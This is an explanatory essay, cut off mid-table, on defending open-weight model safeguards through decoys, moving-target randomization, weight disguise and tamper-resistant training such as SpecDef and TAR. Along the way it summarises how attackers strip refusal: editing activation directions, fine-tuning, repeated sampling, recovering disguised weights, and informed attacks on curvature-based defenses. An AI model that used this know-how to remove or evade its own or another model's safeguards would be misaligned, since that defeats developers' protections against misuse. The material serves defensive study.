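# Decoys, Moving Targets and Imposed Cost as Protection for Open-Weight Model Safeguards

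## What a public weight release gives away, and what cyber deception offers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually build in safeguards before release. The most familiar is trained refusal, which makes the model decline requests for harmful help. But refusal is part of the parameters people download, so anyone can edit a copy to remove it. Cyber deception is an older practice from computer network defense, in which defenders plant false targets and false information for intruders to act on. In 2026 researchers tried to apply it to open-weight models, reasoning that a developer who cannot prevent the editing may still affect what the editor gets from it. However, deception worked in networks largely because defenders kept control of the network, and developers give up that kind of control when they release a model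 publicly.

### Weights, refusal and capability

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) places near the strongest proprietary systems, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights on an enormous body of text until the model predicts it well, and the model gains most of its knowledge at this stage. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals.

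When someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed while each layer of the network computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, from the request. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read and change the activations.

Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse every question about baking bread. The model had already learned thousands of bread recipes in pre-training, and the later training does little to erase them. It makes refusal the most likely reply to questions about bread. If someone undoes that preference for refusing, the model will give the recipes again without being taught anything new.

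Research on real models is consistent with this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially alter once a model has internalized it. Russinovich reviews experiments showing that refusal depends on a small number of activation patterns (one in the early account, several in later studies of newer models), and that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the refusal. An attacker can therefore suppress the refusal and leave most of the rest of the model working.

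Safety removal means changing a model's weights or activations so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Some attackers fine-tune the model and others edit it directly. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken refusal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report* that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove them, and worry mainly about highly motivated malicious actors.

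### Decoys in computer networks

A decoy is a false target or false content that a defender plants for an attacker to act on. Writers usually trace its use on computers to Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who in 1986 found an intruder in the machines of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. The laboratory let the intruder in and watched. Over ten months he attacked about 450 computers and entered more than 30, but he seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes, too short for telephone technicians to trace his line. Stoll's *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988) recounts how the staff then invented a set of memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program, and set alarms on them. The intruder found the files and read for more than an hour, a delay that let the technicians complete the trace. A few months later, the defenders gained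 evidence of espionage when a letter asking for classified information arrived for a secretary who existed only in the memos. Cheswick's *An Evening with Berferd* describes a similar episode at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1991, when he led an intruder on for several months to locate him and study his techniques.

Security engineers turned these improvisations into standard tools. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, defines a honeypot as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". A typical one is a computer that does no real work. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to it, so any connection is probably hostile, and the defender gets few false alarms. Honeypots can also waste a human attacker's time while the organization responds, and "sticky" ones greatly slow automated scans. Attackers who know that a network contains honeypots, but not which machines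 they are, may decide to stay away. However, a honeypot records only the attacks that touch it, and a skilled attacker can eventually recognize one that merely simulates a real system.

A honeyfile applies the idea to a single file. Yuill, Zappe and colleagues (2004) built a system, described in *Honeyfiles*, in which a user might name a file passwords.txt and the file server would alert that user as soon as someone opened it. An intruder has little to judge the file by except its name and location, so he usually has to open it to learn more, which triggers the alert. They put the alarm on the server because an intruder who had taken over a workstation could have found or attacked an alarm there.

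In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues paid more attention to what the files contain. Their documents held realistic bank and email logins, which the researchers monitored so that a thief who tried one would raise an alarm. A thief who suspected decoys would have to sort real documents from false ones, and the researchers hoped eventually to flood the market for stolen data with worthless data. On machines they had deliberately exposed, 20 visitors arrived in the first week and 5 set off an alarm. That rate is hard to interpret because an unknown share of the 20 were just curious.

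Some of these documents also carried a beacon, a hidden element that contacts a remote server when someone opens the file. Of the classic devices, the beacon comes closest to fitting a model developer's situation, because it still works after the file has left the defender's premises. In 26 trials with cooperative recipients, the beacon contacted the server 21 times. In four of the five failures, the recipient used a program other than Adobe's or Microsoft's. A thief can also defeat the beacon by disconnecting the computer from the network.

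Honeywords are false passwords that a system stores beside the real one. Well-run systems store passwords only as hashes, a scrambled form, but a thief who steals the file can often recover them by guessing and comparing. Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed storing *k* entries for each user, one of them genuine, and recommended *k* = 20. A thief who recovers all twenty must pick one to log in with. If the entries look equally plausible, the thief has a 1/*k*, or 5%, chance of picking the real password and a (*k* − 1)/*k*, or 95%, chance of submitting a honeyword and setting off an alarm. Juels and Rivest call a method of generating honeywords ε-flat when ε is the best success rate that any attacker who makes a guess can achieve, so a perfect method has ε = 1/*k*. Methods fall short of this when the user's password carries meaning, as in their example of 57\*flavors, which stands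 out beside 57\*flavrbn and 57\*flavctz.

The scheme needs a record of which entry is genuine. Juels and Rivest keep it on a separate, hardened server, the honeychecker, so that a thief who steals the password file doesn't get it too. The honeychecker stores only a number from 1 to 20 for each user. If the thief also obtains that list, he can tell the real passwords from the honeywords, and the scheme is no more secure than ordinary hashed passwords.

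The honeychecker makes explicit a separation already present in the older devices, in which an attacker could reach the bait but not the part that recorded his activity or raised the alarm. Stoll's recorders sat on the incoming lines, where even an intruder with full privileges on the computer could not see them, and the honeyfile alarm ran on a different machine from the one under attack.

### Cost imposition and moving targets

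MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, describes denial and deception in its guide *What is AE* (2022) as ways to raise the cost and lower the value of an adversary's operations. Cost imposition means making an attack take more time, computing power, skill or checking, without making it impossible. That may be the most a developer of open-weight models can aim for. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defenses can at best make the work sufficiently burdensome.

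The *moving target defense* entry from NIST, the American standards institute, defines the term as controlled change across several dimensions of a system to increase attackers' uncertainty, shorten their window of opportunity and make their probing more costly. Zhuang (2015) explains that the defender changes the configuration so that what the attacker has learned no longer holds, and the attacker has to look for weaknesses again. *Moving Target Techniques* (2016), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, gives the example of an application that can run on several operating systems and processor types. An attack written for one combination may well fail after a switch to another. This defense works only if someone keeps making changes. A developer can randomize a model before publishing it, but the published copy then stays the same, and anyone can study it for as long as they like.

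### What a developer loses at release

The operator of a network, or of a model that customers reach only over the internet, has several powers that a developer loses by making a model's weights public.

| Power | While the defender runs the system | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Logs and alarms show attacks in progress | Private copies send nothing back |
| Later change | The operator can patch, add filters and replace decoys | New versions leave old copies as they were |
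| Secrecy of the inner state | Attackers see outputs; alarms and keys sit elsewhere | Attackers can read every weight and activation |
| Revocation | The operator can close accounts or withdraw the model | Hosting sites can delete a page, while existing copies still run |
| Control of contents | Complete, at any time | Complete until publication, then none |

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show that a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts itself, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively sycophantic and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues still regard removal from hosting platforms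 as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though motivated actors can find copies that others have saved or uploaded elsewhere. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs offer less protection, because they are separate programs that users can choose not to run.

These losses affect the four benefits of deception for network defenders unequally. The alarm is lost completely because no one is monitoring the downloaded model, and most of the deterrence that came from the risk of getting caught is lost too. Delay is still useful, but less so. Delaying the intruder helped Stoll because technicians were tracing a telephone line in the meantime, whereas delaying someone who is running a downloaded model at home only uses up that person's time. Wasted effort and false beliefs depend less on the defender's presence, so a developer can still hope to produce them.

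The last row of the table covers the means of producing them. Until publication, the developer decides what the copy will contain and can leave things out. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though it may also reduce beneficial capabilities. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out entire scientific or engineering domains seems to produce durable safeguards, whereas filtering for niche topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity does not, and one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

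A developer can also add deception to a model before releasing it. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, argues that the deception must be in the weights to survive release, since an attacker will simply discard any components around them. The defenses that researchers built in 2026 accordingly train the model itself, either to carry false signals that draw an attack away from refusal or to give wrong or useless answers once refusal is gone. Russinovich says his own version works only for a first release, because if the public already has an undefended copy of the same model, an attacker can defeat the defense by comparing the two.

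Decoys are harder to use in an open-weight model because legitimate users download the same file as attackers. Bowen and colleagues wanted decoys to be easy for a document's owner to recognize but not for a thief, and an owner can remember which files he planted. A developer can't tell legitimate users which parts of a model to ignore without also telling attackers. The decoy therefore has to stay dormant in ordinary use and appear only after someone has tampered with the model.

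### Kerckhoffs's principle and the demands on a decoy

Attackers can read research papers, so a defense that fails once they read the paper describing it is a poor basis for an irreversible release. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains the cryptographic rule that a system's security should depend only on the choice of its keys, with everything else, including the algorithm, treated as public knowledge. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out the rule in an 1883 article on military cryptography, and Claude Shannon later restated it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas draws the broader lesson that every secret is a potential point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. A model developer cannot replace a secret inside weights that are already published, and attackers can inspect those weights to look for it.

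Deception can be compatible with the principle, even though it needs the attacker to be ignorant of something. In the honeywords scheme, which Juels and Rivest published in full, the position of the real password serves as the key, so a thief who has studied the scheme still does not know which of the twenty passwords is real. Bowen and colleagues wanted decoy documents that an insider could not identify even if he knew about the decoys, but they described finding a scheme that achieves this as an open problem.

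Russinovich reduces the tradition to two requirements. A decoy must be indistinguishable from the real thing within the attacker's "observation budget", the number of looks the attacker can take, and it must remain useful after the method is disclosed. Bowen and colleagues propose testing the first requirement by showing an adversary one decoy and one authentic document and asking which is authentic. A perfect decoy holds the success rate to 1/2, the same as guessing. A stricter version requires the same result even after the adversary has seen any number of known decoys. Someone who has downloaded a model has a very large observation budget, because they can ask it the same question thousands of times, compare the answers and inspect the activations behind each one without anyone noticing.

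To meet the second requirement, a defender needs a substitute for the honeychecker, some knowledge that the attacker needs and the file does not contain. For a model that gives false answers, that knowledge is the truth about the subject. An attacker may know that many answers are wrong and still be unable to tell which, unless he can check them against another source. Russinovich therefore limits his main claim to attackers who have no independent source of correct information. Decoys that protect refusal itself have no comparable secret, because an attacker can find out whether a model still refuses by asking it.

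## Theory: randomization when the attacker holds a copy

Like a decoy, a moving target defense depends on the attacker's ignorance, but it involves no false information. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, compare it with a shell game, in which the operator moves the shells until players lose track of the pea. They write that it is not strictly deception, because the defender does not intend to mislead anyone. This would suit a model developer, since legitimate users would not risk receiving planted falsehoods, but after publishing a model the developer cannot change the copies that attackers hold.

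### The standard model

*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) describes any moving target defense as a triple ⟨*M*, *T*, *C*⟩. *C* is the set of configurations the system can take, *T* is the timing function, which determines when the system switches, and *M* is the movement function, which picks the next configuration from the history of past ones. *M* has to be random, because an attacker who watched for long enough could learn a fixed rule and predict the next configuration.

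*Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a server that changes its internet address every 20 minutes, choosing uniformly at random from addresses of the form 192.122.X.Y. X and Y can each take 256 values, so *C*, the set of possible addresses, has 65,536 members. An attacker who finds the server at noon and returns to the same address at 12:30 will almost certainly find that the server has moved.

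Ballot and colleagues measure the unpredictability of the next configuration by its entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of configuration *x*. Entropy is highest when all configurations are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, it then equals log₂ *N* bits for *N* configurations, or 16 bits for the server. Even when entropy is high, an attacker can keep exploiting a weakness that two successive configurations share. Switching also uses resources and can interrupt the service, so the operator has to weigh security against these drawbacks when choosing how often to switch.

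A developer who publishes a model chooses one configuration from *C*, and every downloaded copy keeps it. *T* never triggers another switch in those copies, so *M* never selects a new configuration. If the developer draws the configuration at random from an enormous set, the attacker starts with an unfamiliar target, but whatever he learns about it also applies to every other copy.

### Guessing a configuration and reading it

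Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) argue in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* that movement often adds less than one might expect, even on a server. In their model, the defender transforms a program using a secret random key. The transformed program handles legitimate inputs as before but responds harmlessly to a certain class of attacks. To succeed, the attacker must build an attack for the right key.

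Suppose there are *N* equally likely keys and the attacker can test one at a time. If the key stays the same, the attacker never needs to test a key twice. The right key is equally likely to be in any position in the attacker's sequence, so the average number of tries is (1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2. If the defender draws a new key after every try, ruling out failed keys no longer helps. Each try succeeds with probability 1/*N*, and the average rises to *N*. Changing the key therefore multiplies the average number of tries by 2*N*/(*N* + 1), which is always less than two. With 65,536 keys, the average rises from about 32,769 tries to 65,536.

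Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, found the same limit for a defense that shuffles the locations of a program's parts in memory. Re-randomizing more often adds at most one bit of security, which means it at most doubles the attacker's expected work. Evans and colleagues recount that the layout Shacham's team attacked had 16 bits of randomness in the part that mattered, and that the attack on a web server took 216 seconds on average. Constant re-randomization could have raised that to about seven minutes.

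An attacker who can read the key needs only one try. Someone who has downloaded a model is close to that position, but he can see every weight without understanding what the weights do. Suppose a developer chose at random among many ways of making a model refuse to discuss bread. An attacker would have to work out which one the developer used, but he could test each guess on his own copy by asking for a bread recipe, and he would have to solve the problem only once. Randomizing before release can therefore make the first attacker do more analysis, but nobody else has to repeat it once someone publishes the answer.

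### Where movement helps most

Evans and colleagues examine five classes of attack and ask what changing the key adds to choosing it randomly once. The last column of the table below applies their reasoning to a copy that the attacker runs.

| Class of attack | Gain from changing the key on a server | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention: uses a weakness that the randomization leaves alone | None | None |
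| Deputy: gets the program to apply its own secret transformation to the attack | None | None, and the attacker controls the program |
| Brute force and entropy reduction: tries many keys, or makes one guess cover many | At most a doubling | None, since the key stays fixed |
| Probing: sends a query that reveals the key, then attacks | Some, if the key changes between query and attack | None, since the key stays fixed |
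| Incremental: learns the key piece by piece | Possibly large | None, since every piece learned stays valid |

The incremental case is the most favorable to the defender. Evans and colleagues consider a four-byte key that an attacker can discover one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so an attacker facing a fixed key needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, although the key has more than four billion possible values. If the server changes the key after every fourth probe, the attacker must guess all four bytes correctly in a row, which is as unlikely as guessing the whole key at once.

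The benefit falls off quickly as changes become rarer. With a change after every 100 probes, the attacker has about a 0.09% chance of success in each round, according to the chapter's formulas. The cumulative chance is under 1% after 1,024 probes but exceeds 90% after roughly 250,000. Evans and colleagues count this rate of change as ineffective. They report that one system could change its keys every tenth of a second with an average increase of 14% in running time, so rapid changes are at least possible for some servers.

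Removing a safeguard from a model is often gradual too. An attacker tries an edit, looks at what changed and adjusts. Moving the target would help most against this kind of learning, which is also the kind that a downloaded copy makes easiest. A developer can still make the target vary, but only while the model runs, from copy to copy, or from release to release.

### Randomness at run time

A developer might add a random step to a model's computation to make it a moving target, as some defended image classifiers do, but a user who downloads the model could switch that step off or hold it at whichever value suited them. The weights are fixed numbers, so the randomness has to come from the program that runs them, and the user controls that program. Users can already remove randomness from language models this way. The program usually picks each next word at random, giving more weight to likelier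 words, but a user can set it to take the most likely word every time.

Evans and colleagues describe a similar weakness in ordinary software. Many programs apply the randomization themselves as they run, so the running program contains both the key and the code that uses it. A remote attacker has to trick the program into using them for him, but an attacker who owns the machine can read them directly.

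Randomization may even help an attacker who leaves it on. Suppose a model refuses questions about bread 99% of the time, independently on each attempt. An attacker who asks the same question 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one recipe, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If the model were hosted, its operator could notice the 300 identical questions and close the account.

Evans and colleagues discuss a design that needs no secret. The operator runs two variants of a program side by side and treats any divergence between them as a sign of attack. The variants are built so that no single input from a given class of attacks can work on both. This satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker gains nothing by knowing how the variants differ. But the design depends on a monitor that gives both variants the same input and compares what they do, and someone who has downloaded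 both variants can run one without the monitor.

### Different copies for different downloaders

A developer could give each downloader a slightly different copy instead of changing one copy over time. An editing method tuned to one copy might then fail on another. Whether this protects anything depends on how many copies the attacker has to break.

Suppose a developer publishes ten variants, and a given method has an independent 10% chance of working on each. An attacker who must defeat all ten succeeds with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, but an attacker who needs only one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same method would have a 10% chance against a single published version. Real variants would share many weaknesses, which would bring the 65% back toward 10%, but variation can still leave the developer worse off by giving attackers more chances to find a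 weak copy.

An attacker who wants to compromise many other people's systems, such as the author of a computer worm, must break every variant. Safety removal is different because one success is enough. Whoever breaks a copy can upload it, and people who download it don't need to know which variant it came from. Per-copy variation makes it harder to share a method, but people can share the modified model instead.

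The closest experiment concerns image classifiers. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) imagine a seller whose model reads road signs in many buyers' cars. A malicious buyer uses his own copy to find an adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and then places the altered sign where another buyer's car will pass. If all the copies are identical, an attack that works on one always works on the others.

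They first tried training copies separately with different random choices, which took about an hour per copy. On two standard image sets, one of traffic signs, between 5% and 27% of the successful adversarial examples also fooled a second copy, depending on the attack. They then developed a method that takes less computation. It adds a small component to an existing model, different for each buyer, which draws the attacker's search toward different errors in different copies. The best version cut the share that fooled a second copy to between 0.5% and 9%. It reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than two percentage points and added 2 kilobytes of storage per copy.

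These are good results for protecting one buyer from another, which was the problem Zhang and colleagues set out to solve, but the defence did much less to protect a copy from its holder. Against the best version, attacks on the malicious buyer's own copy succeeded between 59% and 97.5% of the time, and in four of the six tests the rate was above 94%. The setting also assumes that buyers can query their copies but cannot read the parameters, which the seller hides behind a remote service or protected hardware. When several buyers pooled their copies and averaged the outputs, the differences between copies began to cancel out, and the protection declined steadily as more buyers joined. An open-weight developer has to expect pooling, because anyone can download the model several times.

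Zhang and colleagues suggest that distinct copies might also let a seller trace an attack to the buyer whose copy produced it. For an open-weight model, this would require a record of who received which copy, and the record would be much less useful once people started sharing copies. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on per-copy variation of an open-weight model's safeguards, so the idea rests on theory and analogies such as this one.

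### Changes between releases

A developer can also change the safeguards each time it publishes a new model. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that new versions can hinder attackers. It studies what the operator of an image classifier can do after someone steals it. The operator trains each version with different hidden data, so the versions draw slightly different boundaries between categories. When one leaks, the operator replaces it with another and adds a filter that detects images fitted too closely to the stolen version. The system survived 7 to 10 successive thefts before attacks became effective, and attackers who adapted to the defense typically reduced that number by less than one.

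The operator in this experiment keeps control of the service. Attackers can read every stolen version, but they can query only the current one, and every image they submit passes through the filter. If the developer publishes each version instead, attackers receive the new model and any filter together, and they can keep using the old model. A new release therefore puts pressure on them only if it is enough of an improvement to justify another attack.

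Even then, the new safeguards must differ in a way that affects the attack. Ballot and colleagues warn about successive configurations that share a weakness, and likewise, if the same method works on both models, the change adds little work for the attacker. Automation reduces that work further, because the attacker can rerun a program that searches for a suitable edit. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight releases and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder. Ordinary new releases therefore do not reliably make the attack harder. Safeguards deliberately varied to break attackers' methods might do better, but the comparison did not test them.

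Re-releasing the same model with a different safeguard also lets attackers compare the two versions, and any difference between them is a clue to how the safeguards work. A similar problem led Russinovich to restrict his defense to first releases.

### Publishing weights in disguise

The approaches above leave the weights readable but are meant to make what attackers read less useful. A developer could instead publish the weights in a form that people can run but cannot read or edit.

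Ordinary encryption does not achieve this for an open release. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents an encrypted file format for distributing closed-weight models, in which the user's software decrypts the weights before running the model. A copy of the file is useless to someone without permission to decrypt it. But an open-weight developer wants everyone to be able to run the model, so everyone would have to be able to decrypt it, including people who intend to remove its safeguards.

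Other schemes try to avoid decryption. In TaylorMLP, published in 2024, the developer replaces some of the model's weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a function near a chosen point. Users can compute nearly the same outputs from the coefficients, but up to eight times more slowly. The designers claimed that fine-tuning the disguised model was infeasible, but they didn't prove that the disguise was hard to undo.

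Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, supply definitions against which one can judge such claims. They treat a scheme as a set of procedures for training a model, running it, generating any keys, converting the weights *W* into a released form *W*′, and running *W*′. The scheme is correct if *W*′ gives the same outputs as *W*, within a small tolerance. They then define security through games that an attacker with limited computing power should have only a negligible advantage in winning:

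- In the weight-recovery game, the attacker receives *W*′ and must produce weights close to *W*.
- In the efficient-inference game, the attacker receives *W*′ and an input, and must produce the right output with less computation than running *W*′ would take.
- In the indistinguishability game, the attacker sees two sets of original weights, trained on the same data, and one released form, and must say which set it came from. Guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is 2 |*p* − 1/2|, where *p* is the probability of a correct answer.

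Preventing weight recovery is the weakest of these goals. Yang and colleagues prove, under conditions that fit such schemes, that anyone who can recover the weights can also win the other two games. TaylorMLP fails to meet even this goal, because its coefficients contain each hidden weight in several combinations, which gives an attacker enough equations to solve for it. Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the hidden weights in six models, counting a weight as recovered if the error was under 1%. Recovering the weights of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, at an estimated cost of $0.22.

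A scheme could pass all three games and still fail to preserve refusal. The games concern ownership and efficient use, not whether an attacker can make the released model answer requests it was trained to refuse. In TaylorMLP, the disguised parts pass their results to the rest of the network without concealing them, so an attacker could interfere with the activations without recovering any weights. Yang and colleagues also note that an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model on the disguised model's outputs, a process called distillation. This probably threatens a developer's ownership more than its safeguards, since the new model would also learn from the original's refusals.

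Yang and colleagues cite stronger cryptographic protocols that run a model without revealing its weights and whose security rests on standard assumptions. These protocols need orders of magnitude more time and resources than running the model normally, which is currently too much for running large language models in real time. A developer who chooses a weaker disguise for speed has to choose well the first time, because switching schemes later does not protect copies already released.

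## Theory: how far a release can raise an attacker's cost

A developer who leaves a model's weights readable can still try to make them expensive to change. There is a limit to how much this can cost an attacker because, as Proud and Fram note in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch. Training a large model is very expensive, so in principle a developer can raise the attacker's cost a great deal before reaching that limit.

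### Kinds of cost

A defense can make an attacker need more of at least five things: training steps, computing power, skill, data, and work checking the altered model's answers. In each training step, the attacker shows the model some examples and adjusts the weights slightly. Computing power depends on the number of steps and on the time and memory each one takes, so a defense can raise it without adding steps. Skill includes knowing which method to use and finding settings that work. If the altered model gives false answers, someone has to check them, and later experiments try to measure how much work that takes.

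Most of these costs fall mainly on the first attacker, since others can use the copy he shares. But everyone who relies on the altered model has to check each new answer.

Proud and Fram used a harmless skill to measure how much data an attacker needs to restore an ability that has been removed. They tried to remove an 8-billion-parameter model's ability to write Perl while keeping its ability to write Python and Bash. Editing a single layer worked cleanly in all five runs, but each model then regained at least half of its lost performance from eight training examples. Editing more layers was harder to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, and many of the broader edits damaged the model's ability to write Bash or cut its answers short.

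Making one attack harder achieves little if another remains easy. In a separate experiment, Proud and Fram trained models to refuse questions about film directors and hardened some of them against direct edits to the weights. The hardened models kept between 88.8% and 99.9% of their refusals under such edits, while the ordinary ones kept none. But fine-tuning had removed most refusals from every model, hardened or not, by the first measurement, after eight steps.

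### Why curvature slows training

The most developed theory concerns the number of training steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes resistance to fine-tuning by how fast training converges on the weights the attacker wants.

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the target answers. At each step, the training program computes the slope of the loss, called the gradient, and subtracts the gradient times a step size η from the weights. Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

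A model with one weight, *x*, and a loss of *Lx*²/2 has curvature *L* and slope *Lx*. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore moves the weight from *x* to (1 − η*L*)*x*. If η = 1/*L*, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. If η = 3/*L*, it lands at −2*x*, twice as far from the minimum on the other side, and the next step takes it to 4*x*. Training converges only if η is below 2/*L*, so higher curvature requires a lower learning rate.

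The smaller step size is a problem when it has to suit many weights. With one weight, it would not matter, because the slope is steeper too. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 10,000 and another has a curvature of 1. A step size of 1/10,000 is right for the first, but it moves the second only 0.01% of the remaining distance per step, so halving that distance takes about 6,900 steps.

Better methods lose less time. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which carries momentum over from earlier steps, has the best worst-case rate possible for methods that use only slopes. Rosati and colleagues give the number of steps *k* that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum:

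*k* ≥ √(2*L*‖θ₀ − θ\*‖²/ε) − 1

Here θ₀ is the released weights, θ\* is the weights the attacker is trying to reach, and ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖ is the distance between them. *L* is now an upper limit on the curvature in any direction. Multiplying *L* by 10,000 multiplies the square root by 100, so a run that needed 100 steps would need about 10,000.

This bound assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which language models do not have. It also describes the worst case, so training a particular model may go faster. For other smooth losses, Rosati and colleagues' bound for ordinary gradient descent grows with the square of *L*.

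A defender could also try to increase the distance to the attacker's target, but pre-trained weights are already close to good weights for most tasks, and methods designed to increase the distance have proved ineffective. Trapping training in a bad valley of the loss is also impractical, because such valleys are rare and hard to find, and training can escape them. Rosati and colleagues therefore focus on *L*.

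### SpecDef: stretching weights without changing outputs

Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, large singular values force the curvature of the loss to be large. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in selected layers by a chosen number and adds layers that shrink the same directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel, so the model's outputs stay essentially the same.

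Rescaling a model's weights can interfere with training because a small adjustment that was harmless before can now ruin the output. For example, if a model's output is *a* × *b* and both weights equal 1, adding 0.001 to *b* changes the output from 1 to 1.001. If *a* is rescaled to 10,000 and *b* to 0.0001, the output is still 1, but adding 0.001 to *b* raises it to 11.

The attacker can respond with smaller steps, but computers store weights with limited precision, so rounding erases very small changes. When Proud and Fram retrained a model that had lost its ability to write Perl, rounding to a lower-precision format erased 82% of the recovery made with the smallest steps, but almost none of the recovery made with larger ones. Rounding alone is therefore no defense. SpecDef is meant to make those larger steps unusable.

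Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds, and even a multiplier of a billion changed scores on general tests by no more than about one point. In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model from which another method had removed specialist biology knowledge, and tried to train the knowledge back in. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run at all five step sizes broke the model within a few dozen training steps. They counted the model as broken when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled.

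Fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests gave less uniform results. Some runs still succeeded at a multiplier of 10,000, and it took a multiplier of one million to make every run fail. Small multipliers could even speed up training, because they enlarged the gradient without making the steps unstable. SpecDef also obstructs training on harmless subjects, so it would hinder legitimate users who want to fine-tune the model.

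### Accidents and adversaries

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an informed attacker can overcome their approach and restore fast training with effort that grows only linearly with model size. The theorem applies to a broad class of defenses that slow training by increasing curvature, under standard assumptions about how the network is built.

They measured the attack's memory use and time per step on a model with 360 million parameters, after protecting all its layers. With a multiplier of 10 million, the informed attacker's memory use rose nearly sixfold, from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the average time per step rose less than threefold, from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. By comparison, the accelerated-gradient bound would have allowed for about 3,200 times as many steps if the curvature had risen in proportion to the multiplier.

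For this reason, Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defense, from security, where someone is. They consider SpecDef useful for safety, for instance to stop people from accidentally removing safeguards. They expect even a substantial training cost to deter only adversaries with little skill or few resources, not a state that wants help with weapons.

Preventing accidental damage to safeguards allows gentler methods, because the person doing the training can cooperate. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the directions in the weights that matter most for safety and holds them fixed during harmless fine-tuning. Across four kinds of harmful prompting, the average score for unsafe behavior (lower is better) was 53.84 after ordinary fine-tuning and 14.67 with this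 method. Freezing the same share of weights without first rearranging them gave 33.95. An attacker can avoid the method by fine-tuning in the ordinary way.

### Resistance depends on the attacks tried

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called TAR. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures how much of the blocked behavior the attack recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less. A second objective tries to preserve the model's other abilities.

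Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. On a multiple-choice test of specialist biology, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2% and the best earlier method averaged 61.3%. TAR also lowered accuracy on knowledge the model was supposed to keep, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across three subjects. It did less to preserve refusals. After five attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some step sizes and some forms of fine-tuning that need less compute weakened the defense, and they expected later work to fix this easily.

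The sensitivity was serious. Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defenses by counting the training steps needed to pass 60% on a similar biology test, at up to five step sizes. Two of the defenses in the table below disrupt a model's internal activations. RMU steers activations on the unwanted subject away from their usual values, and RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise.

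| Model | Smallest step size | Second smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
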